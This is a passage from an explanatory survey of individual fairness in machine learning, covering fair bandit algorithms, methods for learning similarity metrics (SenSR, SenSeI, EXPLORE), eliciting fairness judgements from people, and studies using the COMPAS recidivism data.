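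The reverse conversion, which turns a fair algorithm into a learner, shows why fairness is so demanding. It pairs a real applicant with an invented rival and raises the rival's merit in small steps from 0 to 1. A fair algorithm may favour one of them only if that one has more merit, so the point where its preference switches reveals the applicant's merit to within a step or two. If the algorithm gives both the same chance at several steps, the learner outputs "I don't know". But equal chances for people of unequal merit add to regret, so an algorithm with low regret can't do this often. A fair algorithm therefore has to learn everybody's merit precisely, whereas an ordinary one can ignore an option that looks poor.

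For linear relations, where expected repayment is a weighted sum of d features, the fair algorithm's regret grows polynomially with d and k. It can grow much faster for conjunctions, which are lists of conditions that must all hold. For example, an applicant might repay if they have a degree, a clean driving record and no past default. An unfair algorithm can start by treating every feature as required, try people at random when nobody qualifies, and strike off any feature that a successful borrower lacked. Its regret grows only linearly with d, but when someone does qualify, it gives no chance to good applicants who lack a feature it hasn't yet struck off. A fair algorithm can't do that, and its worst-case regret grows in proportion to 2^d, which exceeds a billion for 30 features. This bound depends on an unlucky sequence of applicants, so regret may be lower with real ones.

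### Where the strong assumption enters

All the results with features assume realizability, so they hold only if the designer has chosen a family of functions that contains the true one. If not, the confidence intervals can shrink around the wrong numbers. Suppose people who have spent 0, 5 and 10 years in their job repay 50, 90 and 70 percent of their loans. A lender who fits a straight line to equal numbers of people from each group will predict 60, 70 and 80 percent. With enough data, the lender becomes confident that ten-year employees are better risks than five-year employees, and favours the ten-year employees even though they repay less.

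A lender that scores applicants on a single feature would notice the bend on a graph. With dozens of features, few applicants share the same combination, so such errors are much harder to spot.

FairBandits needs no functional form because it only estimates averages, but it treats all members of a population as interchangeable. Joseph and colleagues describe this as the case of a loan officer who has already sorted applicants into k categories. Ana's guarantee then applies only to the average of Ana's category, so dropping realizability brings back much of the weakness of group fairness.

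A compromise is to assume only that outcomes change gradually with features. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) tests fair algorithms under both linear and smooth relations. In both cases, the algorithms made far fewer unfair decisions than standard methods, with competitive regret. However, the smooth test used only two features, and the amount of data smooth methods need usually grows very quickly with the number of features.

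### Larger pools of applicants

*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumptions that each population has one applicant and each round has one winner, which are unrealistic in hiring and lending. Up to k applicants arrive in each round, from any mixture of groups, and the decision-maker may choose one, a fixed number or everyone who seems worth choosing. The fairness rule applies to every pair of applicants, and the algorithm does not need data on group membership. It accepts whole chains of applicants, starting from the top, and holds a lottery only in the last chain if there are too few places for everybody in it. If places are unlimited, it needs no lottery.

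These algorithms assume one linear relation for everyone. When each of k populations has its own linear relation, the new analysis still improves on the old bound. With d features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee becomes useful after d²k⁴ rounds instead of d³k⁶. For ten features and five populations, that is about 60,000 rounds instead of 16 million, but 60,000 is still more loans than many lenders make.

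Joseph and colleagues also measured how often an ordinary algorithm breaks the rule. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds with ten applicants each, a version of UCB passed over nearly 400 people, about 0.4 percent of all applicants, in favour of somebody less qualified. In a second simulation with a majority and a minority population, this happened more often to the majority, because UCB rates people more generously when it has less data on them.

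Joseph and colleagues object to tolerating even a few of these rare violations, because they see no way to allow a small fraction of unfair rounds without also allowing discrimination against an equally small population. Rothblum and Yona's relaxed Lipschitz rule has the same weakness.

However, strict fairness can force an algorithm to keep choosing at random forever. This happens when the options form a continuous circle instead of a finite list. Every option then has neighbours that the algorithm can't distinguish from it, and these links join all the options into one chain.

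### Acting on partial evidence

FairBandits holds an even lottery until one applicant is almost certainly better, so a slight suspicion and a strong one lead to the same odds. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, propose matching people's chances to the evidence. If Ana has an 80 percent probability of being the better applicant, she should rank above Ben 80 percent of the time. For longer lists, someone with a 30 percent probability of belonging in the top ten should appear there at least 30 percent of the time. A designer can relax this by requiring only a fraction φ of that probability.

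Thompson sampling satisfies the full rule. It draws a plausible merit for each person from the current probability distribution and ranks people by the results. Singh and colleagues tested it on film ratings, where it reduced a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point in the main experiment. They also used it to recommend papers to 248 people at a 2020 data-mining conference, while another 213 received ordinary rankings. The fair rankings roughly halved the number of papers with the least exposure. People in both groups browsed about 11 pages, but those who saw the fair rankings read an average of 2.7 abstracts, compared with 3.7 in the other group. None of the differences in use was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop in use.

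The full rule can lead to much worse recommendations when a decision-maker knows little about one group. Singh and colleagues imagine a job portal that knows of one excellent majority candidate. One of 100 minority candidates is slightly better, but the portal can't tell which. The full rule gives each minority candidate a 1 percent chance of being recommended and the majority candidate none, so the portal nearly always recommends somebody unsuitable. Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this because it gives the portal a strong reason to learn more about minority candidates, though an employer with a vacancy to fill may disagree.

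This approach doesn't need a linear relation, but it needs a trustworthy probability distribution over merit. If that distribution is biased against a group, the rankings will be too. Singh and colleagues accept this and argue that judgements about bias belong in the distribution, where others can inspect and dispute them. The lottery itself is harder to check, because an auditor can test whether a website randomizes properly over thousands of visits, but not whether an employer really drew lots for one job.

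*Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (2021) objects that the best option shouldn't take everything even when merit is known, and instead makes each option's chance of being chosen proportional to its merit. If merit is average repayment, A and B get 55 and 45 percent of the loans. If it is the square of average repayment, they get 61 and 39 percent. Choosing this merit function is as much a value judgement as choosing a distance. The guarantee is also weaker, because the algorithm can't match the right proportions while it is still learning. It therefore limits the total shortfall, called fairness regret, instead of promising fairness in every round.

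Some recent papers call this proportional rule "meritocratic fairness". Sharma, Jain and Dhamal (2026), in *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*, apply it where the decision-maker picks a team and sees only the team's total result. They define a member's merit as the average amount that person adds to teams within the size limit. Over T rounds, any algorithm's worst-case fairness regret grows at least in proportion to T^(2/3), and theirs matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) guarantees each group a share of the selections and applies the proportional rule within each group. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a version of the original rule for decisions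 with lasting effects. This version forbids favouring an action with a lower long-term reward.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All these rules measure merit by outcomes, so they can't correct for bias in those outcomes. Suppose 60 percent of the workers from each of two populations do well, but supervisors overlook one in six successes among workers from the second. The records then show success rates of 60 and 50 percent. After about 740 hires from each population, simple 95 percent confidence intervals no longer overlap, and an algorithm that follows these rules may stop hiring from the second population. More data would narrow the intervals without correcting the recorded rates. Joseph and colleagues say that their definition is not guaranteed to correct for past inequities or biased data.

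Chouldechova and Roth point out that correcting the records requires either knowing how the measurement is biased or judging what unbiased data would look like. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues, 2022) takes the second approach by comparing people only with members of their own group. An applicant at the 90th percentile of one group counts as better than one at the 80th percentile of another, whatever their raw scores. This also helps when outcomes aren't comparable, such as when a university chooses between researchers in fields with very different citation habits.

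In the supervisors example, ranking within groups would correct the error if the supervisors overlooked successes at the same rate throughout the population, because everybody would keep their place in the order. It wouldn't help people whom the supervisors undervalued more than other members of their group. The method still assumes that features and outcomes are linearly related and that applicants from different groups arrive independently of one another. Under these assumptions, Grazzi and colleagues prove that the total shortfall in rank grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Their ideal policy selects each group equally often on average.

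If the groups really differ in expected outcomes, this policy will sometimes choose the less qualified of two applicants, which meritocratic fairness forbids. An employer therefore has to decide how much of the recorded gap is bias before choosing between the two rules, and it can't determine that from its hiring records.

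## Learning the distance from a few questions or from data

Ranking people by merit avoids the need for a distance between them, but it ties fairness to recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Other researchers still used a distance but did not assume that somebody had already supplied it. Nobody can realistically specify it for every pair, since even 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs.

### Distances for a random sample of pairs

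Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, suppose that a panel of experts scores the distance for a random sample of pairs. The scores may be noisy, as long as the errors average to zero. The true distance can follow any pattern, even one that no algorithm could learn.

A sample can't reveal the distance between two particular people whom the experts never compared, so Kim and colleagues weaken the promise. Their rule, metric multifairness, starts from a large collection of sets of pairs. One set might pair renters with homeowners who earn the same. For each set S in the collection, the rule requires

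average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ,

where f(x) is person x's chance of approval, d is the distance and τ is a small allowance. If every set held a single pair, this would be the Lipschitz condition with a little slack. In larger sets, good treatment of some pairs can make up for bad treatment of others. Suppose a set holds 100 pairs, each 0.05 apart. A lender that treats 95 of the pairs identically, but approves one person and rejects the other in the remaining five, has an average gap of 0.05 and passes.

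The rule still protects most pairs in any set whose members are close together. If the average distance in a set and τ are both 0.01, the two people's chances differ by at most 0.2 more than their distance in at least 90 percent of the pairs. An applicant cannot tell whether they are in one of the remaining pairs.

The strength of the guarantee depends on which sets of pairs the collection contains. If it contains only broad sets, such as all pairs of one person from one race and one from another, the average distance may be large because one group has better credit overall. A lender could then favour unqualified members of that group over qualified members of the other. A richer collection would also include a set that pairs the qualified members of both groups. Kim and colleagues suggest using every set that a short decision tree can identify, much as related work requires calibration within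 many groups.

The number of distances required grows slowly with the number of sets, less than doubling when the collection goes from a million sets to a trillion. It grows faster with precision, since halving τ quadruples the sample. Making the smallest set a quarter of its size also quadruples it. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because the algorithm must repeatedly search the collection for a set that breaks the rule, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method works for every collection. Kim and colleagues proved these results but did not test the method on data.

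### Sorting people around a reference person

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) tries to recover more of the distance by asking an arbiter whether person a is closer to b or to c, and by asking for the distance between two people as a number. Ilvento assumes the arbiter knows the field, has no explicit biases, and can recognize who is similar to whom without being able to write down a formula. Since most people aren't used to giving consistent numbers, the method asks for as few as possible.

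This approach works because a lender can safely underestimate distances. If two people are 0.3 apart and the lender assumes 0.2, it will treat them more alike than it has to, which may make its decisions less accurate but isn't unfair. Ilvento uses the term "submetric" for a distance that never overestimates the true one by more than a small error.

To build one, the method chooses a reference person r and uses the inequality

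|d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y).

The difference between two people's distances from r never overstates the distance between them, because of the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The arbiter sorts everyone by distance from r, using only comparisons, and then gives the numerical distances of the first and last person on the list. If the two numbers differ by more than the permitted error, the method splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half. Otherwise it gives everyone in that stretch the same value. For 1,000 people, the sorting takes about 10,000 comparisons. With a permitted error of 0.05, the method needs on the order of 20 numerical answers.

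With a single reference person r, the submetric can underestimate distances. Two applicants who are each 0.3 from r could be identical or 0.6 apart, and the submetric puts them at distance 0 either way. The remedy is to use several reference people and keep the largest estimate for each pair. If the people whose distances matter each have at least 4 percent of the population nearby, Ilvento's formula for randomly chosen references gives about 155 references at 95 percent confidence. Sorting 1,000 people separately around each reference would take roughly 1.5 million comparisons, although Ilvento expects that choosing references more cleverly would reduce this number.

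To handle new applicants, an algorithm must predict from their features whether they are within a given distance of each reference person. Ilvento assumes that it can learn to do this. Even then, the method may overestimate the distance for a small share of random pairs, so it can't protect every new applicant.

Ilvento also assumes either one arbiter or several who always agree, and that their answers never change or contradict each other. A relaxed version lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide and give slightly wrong numbers, but the arbiter must still answer clear comparisons correctly. Like the work of Kim and colleagues, this is a mathematical result and used no answers from real people.

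### A distance with adjustable weights

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to assume that the distance has a simple form. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, a straight-line distance after a matrix has reweighted and mixed the features. With two features it is

d = √(a·u² + 2b·u·v + c·v²),

where u and v are the gaps between two people on each feature, and a, b and c are the weights to learn. Suppose Ana earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,000 towards her debts, while Ben earns $4,300 and pays $1,400. In thousands of dollars, the gaps are 0.3 and 0.4.

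| a, b, c | What counts | Distance between Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | Income and debt payments separately | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Income only | 0.3 |
| 1, −1, 1 | Income left after debt payments | 0.1 |

The weight b mixes the two features, so in the last row Ben's higher income offsets most of his higher payments. With 20 features there are 210 weights, far fewer than the number of pairs of people in any sizeable population.

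The drawback of this simplicity is that only the gaps between people's feature values matter. An extra $300 a month counts the same for someone who earns $2,000 as for someone who earns $20,000. A designer can transform the features first, for example by taking the logarithm of income, but then has to justify the transformation.

### Learning the weights from examples

In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) assume that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree. They collect examples that should count as similar and fit a Mahalanobis distance to them.

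Their first method, FACE, uses groups of examples that should differ only in irrelevant ways. It finds the directions in which the members of a group vary most and excludes them from the distance. Part of the error shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the rest depends on how well the groups are chosen. If irrelevant differences within a group vary 11 times as much as everything else, this second part is at most 0.1. If they vary only twice as much, the bound rises to 1, the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing however many examples there are.

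The second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that the chance of a pair being labelled comparable falls with the squared distance, from 100 percent at 0 to 54 percent at 1 and 9 percent at 3. It then chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. EXPLORE handles inconsistent labels better, while FACE makes better use of large, uniform groups.

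Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and pick up stereotypes from the text used to train them. They treated 1,200 popular baby names as comparable because a name should not affect a task such as screening résumés. With an ordinary distance, seven unwanted associations were statistically significant, including one between European-American names and pleasant words. EXPLORE and the most thorough version of FACE each removed five of the seven. Both kept harmless associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasant words. Neither removed the association of mathematics with men and the arts with women, perhaps because the examples contained only names.

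For a test on people, Mukherjee and colleagues used the Adult data, census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They labelled a man and a woman comparable if they were in the same income bracket, and any two people not comparable if their brackets differed, without asking anyone to judge who was similar. This builds any pay discrimination into the distance. If an employer underpays a woman so that she falls into the lower bracket, she counts as not comparable to an equally skilled man in the higher one.

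### Training a model to respect a learned distance

Once a designer has a distance, the model still has to be trained to treat people who are close under it similarly. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) introduced a method for this called SenSR. It simulates a hostile auditor who, for each training example, looks for a nearby point where the model performs worse, such as the same résumé with a different name. Each move to a new point carries a penalty that grows with distance, and SenSR limits the average penalty. The model then trains on the points the auditor found, and the process repeats.

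Yurochkin and colleagues applied SenSR to a network that classifies words as positive or negative. An ordinary network scored typically white names much more positively than typically African-American ones, with an average gap of 7.0 on its internal scale. SenSR, using a distance learned from a general list of baby names, reduced the gap to 0.3, while accuracy fell only from 95 to 94 percent. A learned distance can also fit its examples too closely. When the researchers built it from the names used in the test, the gap fell to 0.1, but the network did worse on a related task. Its scores for "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" differed by 1.1, compared with 0.2 when the distance came from the general list.

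SenSR compares a model's errors on similar people, which ties fairness to accuracy. *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) compares the model's outputs instead. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective, equal to the largest average change in output that an auditor can cause by moving people a short distance on average. A designer can adjust the weight on this penalty to trade accuracy against fairness.

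Both methods control an average, so one badly treated person hardly affects the result. But SenSeI limits how many such people there can be. If the penalty is 0.01, at most 10 percent of people have a counterpart within the permitted distance whose output differs from theirs by 0.1 or more.

### "Is i more similar to j or to k?"

Olson and colleagues combine a Mahalanobis distance with Ilvento's comparison questions, but drop the numerical questions and allow for mistakes in the answers. In their example, an expert looks at three chest X-rays and says whether the first is more similar to the second or to the third in its evidence of pneumonia.

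The answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into scores. The chance that a respondent says i is closer to k than to j is

exp(d(i, j)²) / (exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²)).

If the squared distances are 3 to j and 1 to k, the respondent correctly picks k 88 percent of the time. This falls to 55 percent if the squared distances differ by only 0.2, and if they are equal, the respondent is equally likely to pick either one. Mistakes therefore become less common as the difference grows.

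The algorithm searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in whichever direction improves the fit. From a poor starting point, this might be slow or settle on the wrong weights. Both problems are much less likely close to the true weights, so the algorithm first finds a starting point near them.

For each person i, the algorithm constructs a random walk among the other people that tends to move towards those whom respondents judged farther from i. The share of time the walk spends at each person indicates how far that person is from i, up to a constant that the algorithm then removes. This produces a rough table of all the distances. The algorithm then uses eigenvectors, which pick out the main directions in the table, to convert it into a first estimate of the weights, called a spectral start.

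The main theorem says that after T steps of gradient descent with n people, the error in the matrix of weights is at most a constant times

e^(−T) + 1/n.

The first term soon becomes negligible, so the number of people limits the accuracy. The theorem assumes that respondents answer a fixed share of all possible questions, and the number of possible questions grows with the cube of n. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many people and about eight times as many answers.

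In the simulated datasets, there were 1,685,040 possible questions about 120 people with 20 features each, and the algorithm received answers to about half of them. At ten seconds an answer, a human expert would need more than 2,300 hours, or over a year of full-time work. The algorithm may work with fewer answers, but these experiments don't show how many fewer. Even a modest number of answers could be hard to collect. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) points out that comparisons may be harder to obtain than ratings of single cases, which existing records often contain.

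Olson and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated answers instead of asking people. For each dataset, including real records on employment, credit card default and diabetes, they generated a random matrix of weights, treated it as the true distance, and simulated answers from the Bradley-Terry model. The algorithm converged quickly to the true weights in every case. They then used SenSeI to train a neural network with the estimated distance and checked whether the network was equally fair under the true distance.

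The table gives two measures of fairness, each under the estimated distance and then under the true one. The average measure is the factor by which a model's error grows when an auditor moves people to nearby points, so a value close to 1 is good. The worst-pair measure is the largest ratio of the difference in two people's outputs to the distance between them, and lower is better.

| Data | Average measure | Worst-pair measure |
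|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.000, 0.998 | 7.4, 6.4 |
| Credit card default | 0.998, 1.003 | 2.5, 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 1.001, 1.000 | 2.4, 2.5 |
| Community crime | 1.110, 1.183 | 6.2, 5.9 |
| Simulated, correlated features | 0.999, 1.002 | 13.6, 26.1 |

On the average measure, the two distances agree to within 1 percent except in the crime data, where they differ by 6 percent. They agree much less on the worst pair. In the simulated data in the last row, the worst treatment was almost twice as bad under the true distance as under the estimated one. Olson and colleagues prefer the average measure because a tiny error in a small distance can greatly change the worst ratio. That is a fair statistical point, but the original Lipschitz condition is about the worst pair.

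The method depends on several assumptions that the experiments made true by design:

- A single true distance exists, all respondents share it, and it has the Mahalanobis form.
- Only a few combinations of features matter. The simulations used three.
- The recorded features contain everything that should count.
- Respondents err at random, in the way that the Bradley-Terry model describes.

The last assumption rules out the shared biases that Fleisher warned about. If all the experts wrongly treat patients from one hospital as different, the algorithm will learn that mistake as part of the "true" distance. The first assumption is doubtful too. According to *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020), people's judgements of similarity are unlikely to follow a formula as simple as the Mahalanobis distance, even if they fit some metric.

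### What a fairness certificate proves

SenSR and SenSeI both provide a certificate for designers who want proof that a trained model is fair. The certificate is a number calculated from a sample, and with high probability it is close to its value in the whole population. For SenSeI, the number is the fairness penalty.

The proven margin of error is wide. If the largest possible distance and the largest possible difference in output are both 1, and the auditor may move people by 0.1 on average, it takes about 23 million examples to bring one term of the bound alone below 0.1. The real error is probably much smaller, since bounds of this kind cover the worst case. The certificate also requires finding the worst nearby points, which is difficult in practice with neural networks, and a search that misses them will make the network look fairer than it is.

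Formal certificates are meant to replace such a search with a proof. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites Wicker and colleagues (2023) and Zhang and Sun (2025) for work on certifying deep networks, or on training them to satisfy a fairness guarantee by construction.

Any certificate of this kind takes the distance as given, so a discriminatory model can still pass if the distance places the people the model harms far from everyone else. The error bound in the analysis of SenSR includes a term for the difference between the chosen distance and the right one, and this term doesn't shrink as the sample grows. A designer would have to know the right distance already to calculate this term.

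### Why consistency scores can mislead

Many experiments report a consistency score rather than a certificate. The score is the share of cases in which a model makes the same decision for people who should count as alike. On the Adult data, Yurochkin and colleagues copied each person's record and changed only "husband" to "wife" or the reverse, then did the same with race and gender. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the test with a distance from EXPLORE. Balanced accuracy here is the average of a model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else.

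| Method | Balanced accuracy | Consistent for husband and wife | Consistent across race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Race and gender information removed first | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% |
| SenSR with EXPLORE | 79.4% | 96.6% | 98.7% |

The second row shows how much the consistency score depends on the test. A network that can't directly use race or gender gets a perfect score when those entries are changed, but its prediction changes for 13 percent of people when "husband" becomes "wife". A model that treats everyone identically passes both tests, just as it satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so a consistency score means little without a measure of accuracy.

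Other scores compare real people who are close together, which again requires a distance. Lv and colleagues use the straight-line distance between standardized features. In one dataset of German borrowers, they count two people as similar if the distance between them is below a cutoff, set so that 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent of all pairs qualify. These cutoffs depend on how the data are spread out and involve no judgement about which borrowers deserve similar treatment.

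Lv and colleagues cite Waller and colleagues (2025) as part of a search for measures that go beyond simple consistency. Their own experiments show why one might want such measures. They simulated applicants who change their features to resemble people a classifier has already accepted. On synthetic data, the share of similar pairs with different decisions fell from 14.8 percent when applicants acted independently to 10.2 percent when they copied their peers. The classifier was the same in both cases, and its score improved because the applicants had moved closer to the people it already accepted.

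## Asking people which defendants should be treated alike

Olson and colleagues simulated their experts' answers, while both Kim and colleagues and Ilvento assumed a panel or an arbiter without recruiting one. Other researchers have asked real people who deserves similar treatment. Most asked about criminal defendants, because one set of court records was public and already familiar.

### The COMPAS data

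COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime on a scale from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it when deciding whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how ProPublica, a news organization, obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. The table shows its main findings, from a file of 7,214 defendants.

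| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Not rearrested, but rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Rearrested, but rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Medium and high ratings that a rearrest followed | 63% | 59% |

The error rates in the middle rows differ greatly, while the predictive values in the last row are close. This is the conflict between statistical definitions described at the start.

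The COMPAS file has faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica kept people with less than two years of records if they had reoffended but dropped them if they had not. This raised the recidivism rate in the file from about 36 percent to 45 percent. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarizes further objections by Bao and colleagues, including bias in the outcome, errors in recording race, and racial bias in the other features. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, adds that the file does not clearly show which defendants the court detained before trial. It also repeats advice not to use COMPAS to demonstrate new methods, because results taken out of context could mislead the debate on criminal justice.

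These faults matter less when researchers only need realistic profiles to show respondents. But any accuracy figure calculated from the file measures how well a model predicts arrests, which may be biased.

### Four answers about two people

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, do not use a distance measure. They assume that people who cannot define fairness can still recognize it in a particular case. Their example is a tweet by the former tennis player James Blake. After an umpire penalized Serena Williams for a verbal exchange in the 2018 US Open final, Blake wrote that he had said worse without a penalty. He did not define fair umpiring, but his tweet implies the constraint that umpires should treat Williams at least as well as they treat him.

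For any two people A and B, a respondent can choose among four answers:

- A and B should get the same treatment.
- A should do at least as well as B.
- B should do at least as well as A.
- Any difference is acceptable.

A distance cannot represent the second and third answers because it is the same in both directions. Respondents also don't have to estimate how far apart people are, or compare three people at once as in Olson and colleagues' triplet questions.

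Jung and colleagues allow answers that fit no metric. A respondent may want equal treatment for Ana and Ben, and for Ben and Cara, but accept any difference between Ana and Cara. No metric fits these answers, because if Ana and Cara are both at distance 0 from Ben, they are at distance 0 from each other. The problem still always has a solution, since a rule that treats everyone identically satisfies all such answers. However, the more people these chains of answers link, the less a model can distinguish between them, and the less accurate it becomes.

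A designer can relax the constraints in two ways. Suppose a respondent said that x′ should do at least as well as x, and write h(x) for x's chance of a good outcome. The rule is

h(x) − h(x′) ≤ γ + α,

where γ is a slack that every pair receives and α is this pair's excess beyond it. A second setting, η, limits the average excess over all the comparisons, with each excess weighted by the share of respondents who asked for that constraint.

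Suppose Blake goes free 80 percent of the time and Williams 50 percent of the time. The gap of 0.3 exceeds the allowed slack, γ = 0.1, by 0.2. If half the respondents said that Williams should do at least as well as Blake, the pair adds half of that excess, 0.1, to the total that η limits. When η is zero, no pair that a respondent constrained may exceed the slack. When η is larger, a few pairs can exceed it by a lot as long as the average excess stays low.

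### Turning the constraints into a game

An ordinary learning algorithm minimizes errors and does not account for pairs of defendants. Jung and colleagues can still use one by setting up a game between two parts of the same program. A learner chooses classifiers, and a reweighter puts penalties on the constraints that those classifiers violate.

1. The reweighter starts by giving every constraint the same small weight.
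2. The learner converts these weights into costs for individual people. If x′ should do at least as well as x, the weight on that constraint makes a good outcome for x more expensive and a good outcome for x′ cheaper. The learner adds the cost of wrong predictions and picks the classifier with the lowest total cost.
3. The learner also chooses which pairs may exceed the slack, and pays a price for each exception.
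4. The reweighter increases the weight on constraints that the new classifier violates and reduces it on those that the classifier satisfies with room to spare. It raises the price of exceptions if the learner used more of them than η allows.
5. The players repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The final rule draws one of the learner's classifiers at random.

This works because the reweighter's updates guarantee low regret, which means it can't score much worse than the best fixed weights in hindsight. If the final rule still favoured x over x′ by much more than the settings allow, the reweighter would have scored far higher by keeping all its weight on that pair from the start. Low regret rules this out, so no pair can have a large violation at the end.

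With 5,829 defendants, and limits of 10 on both the total weight and the penalty for exceptions, the proof's formula gives about 1.9 million rounds of the game. That would bring the error rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible and keep each pair within 0.11 of its limit. But in the experiments, 1,000 rounds were enough. The proof also assumes that the learner always finds the classifier with the lowest loss, which is computationally hard in the worst case, so the researchers used a heuristic.

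The proven guarantee is weaker for new people than for those in the sample. It ensures only that the average excess over randomly drawn pairs will be close to the sample average, so it doesn't protect any particular new pair.

### What 43 students asked for

Jung and colleagues tried the method with 43 undergraduates, each of whom saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. The profiles showed sex, age, race, juvenile and adult criminal history and the severity of the charge, but not whether the person was later rearrested. The study was simpler than the framework, since the students judged only whether the two defendants should get equal treatment. They received no guidance on fairness, so a student who thought that the police watch minorities too closely could, for instance, discount a Black defendant's prior offences.

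The researchers then trained a separate model for each student, with η at zero, and varied γ. A model without constraints made the wrong prediction for 32 percent of defendants. With the most demanding students' constraints, the error rate rose to 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin. A fully optimized model should do slightly better, because labelling everybody low-risk would satisfy every constraint and be wrong only about the 46 percent of defendants in the cleaned data who reoffended. The worst results may therefore be partly due to the heuristic.

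Enforcing the students' views reduced accuracy by widely different amounts. For some students, a small increase in error removed most of the unfairness. For others, every reduction in unfairness required a proportional loss of accuracy. Students who constrained more pairs generally had less accurate models, with a correlation of 0.69 when γ was 0.3. But among students who had each chosen about 16 constraints, error rates still varied by nearly eight percentage points. The number of constrained pairs in which only one person reoffended predicted error less well than the total number of constrained pairs, with a correlation of 0.49, even though treating such a pair equally makes a mistake about one of the two people more likely.

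The researchers also pooled all 1,432 constraints, set γ to zero and varied η. The model's error rate matched that of an unconstrained model once the average violation was about 25 percent, which they interpret as roughly a quarter of the constraints causing all the difficulty. A less encouraging reading is that a model trained only for accuracy breaks about a quarter of what the students asked for, and that fixing those violations accounts for all the accuracy lost through fairness.

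All these results describe the defendants used for training. Even among them, the method protects only people who appear in a comparison. The sample contains about 17 million possible pairs, and the students saw at most 2,150. If the researchers drew each student's pairs independently, nearly half of the defendants appeared in no pair.

### Distances from former jurors' ratings

A fitted distance can fill such gaps, because it applies to every pair. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* estimated one from ratings of individual defendants. The researchers recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury and kept the 20 who passed checks on attention and speed. Each participant used a five-point scale to rate how likely each of 200 defendants was to commit another crime within two years, and said whether that defendant should get bail.

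The former jurors disagreed much more about bail than their average answers suggest.

| Juror's own rating of the risk | Average share granted bail | Strictest juror | Most lenient juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 84.7% | 50% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

Two jurors could therefore agree on a defendant's risk and still disagree about what to do. This is a problem for the study's main assumption, that people's ratings reflect the fairness metric they follow. The distances came from ratings of risk, so they show which defendants people expect to behave alike. If someone thought young defendants were likely to reoffend but still wanted leniency for them, the risk ratings would not show the preference for leniency. The researchers also paid participants a bonus for each bail decision that matched the defendant's actual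 record, which encouraged them to predict accurately rather than make moral judgements.

The researchers fitted Mahalanobis distances with three standard methods, using 140 defendants for training and 60 for testing. The fitted distances were only slightly better than straight-line distance at predicting a defendant's rating from those of similar defendants. They were clearly better at ordering defendants so that those with similar ratings were closer together than those with very different ones. In a separate test on COMPAS's own scores, one of the methods reduced the share of wrongly ordered comparisons from 31–40 percent to 29–38 percent, depending on how large a difference in scores counted. The larger changes were about as big as the variation between repeated runs.

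### Whether race, sex and age should count

Anyone designing a distance between people has to decide which features to include. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, tried to answer this question with an experiment. They trained a model to predict rearrest for a violent offence, using court records of roughly 25,000 defendants in Maryland. From these records they picked 14 pairs of defendants who had very similar criminal histories but whom the model rated differently, one as low-risk and the other as high-risk. They then asked 234 people whether the different ratings were fair.

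Four groups saw the same pairs of defendants. One group saw only criminal history, and the others also saw race, sex or age. In ten of the pairs, the two defendants differed in all three.

| Information shown | Ratings judged fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| With race | 55.9% |
| With sex | 54.2% |
| With age | 58.5% |

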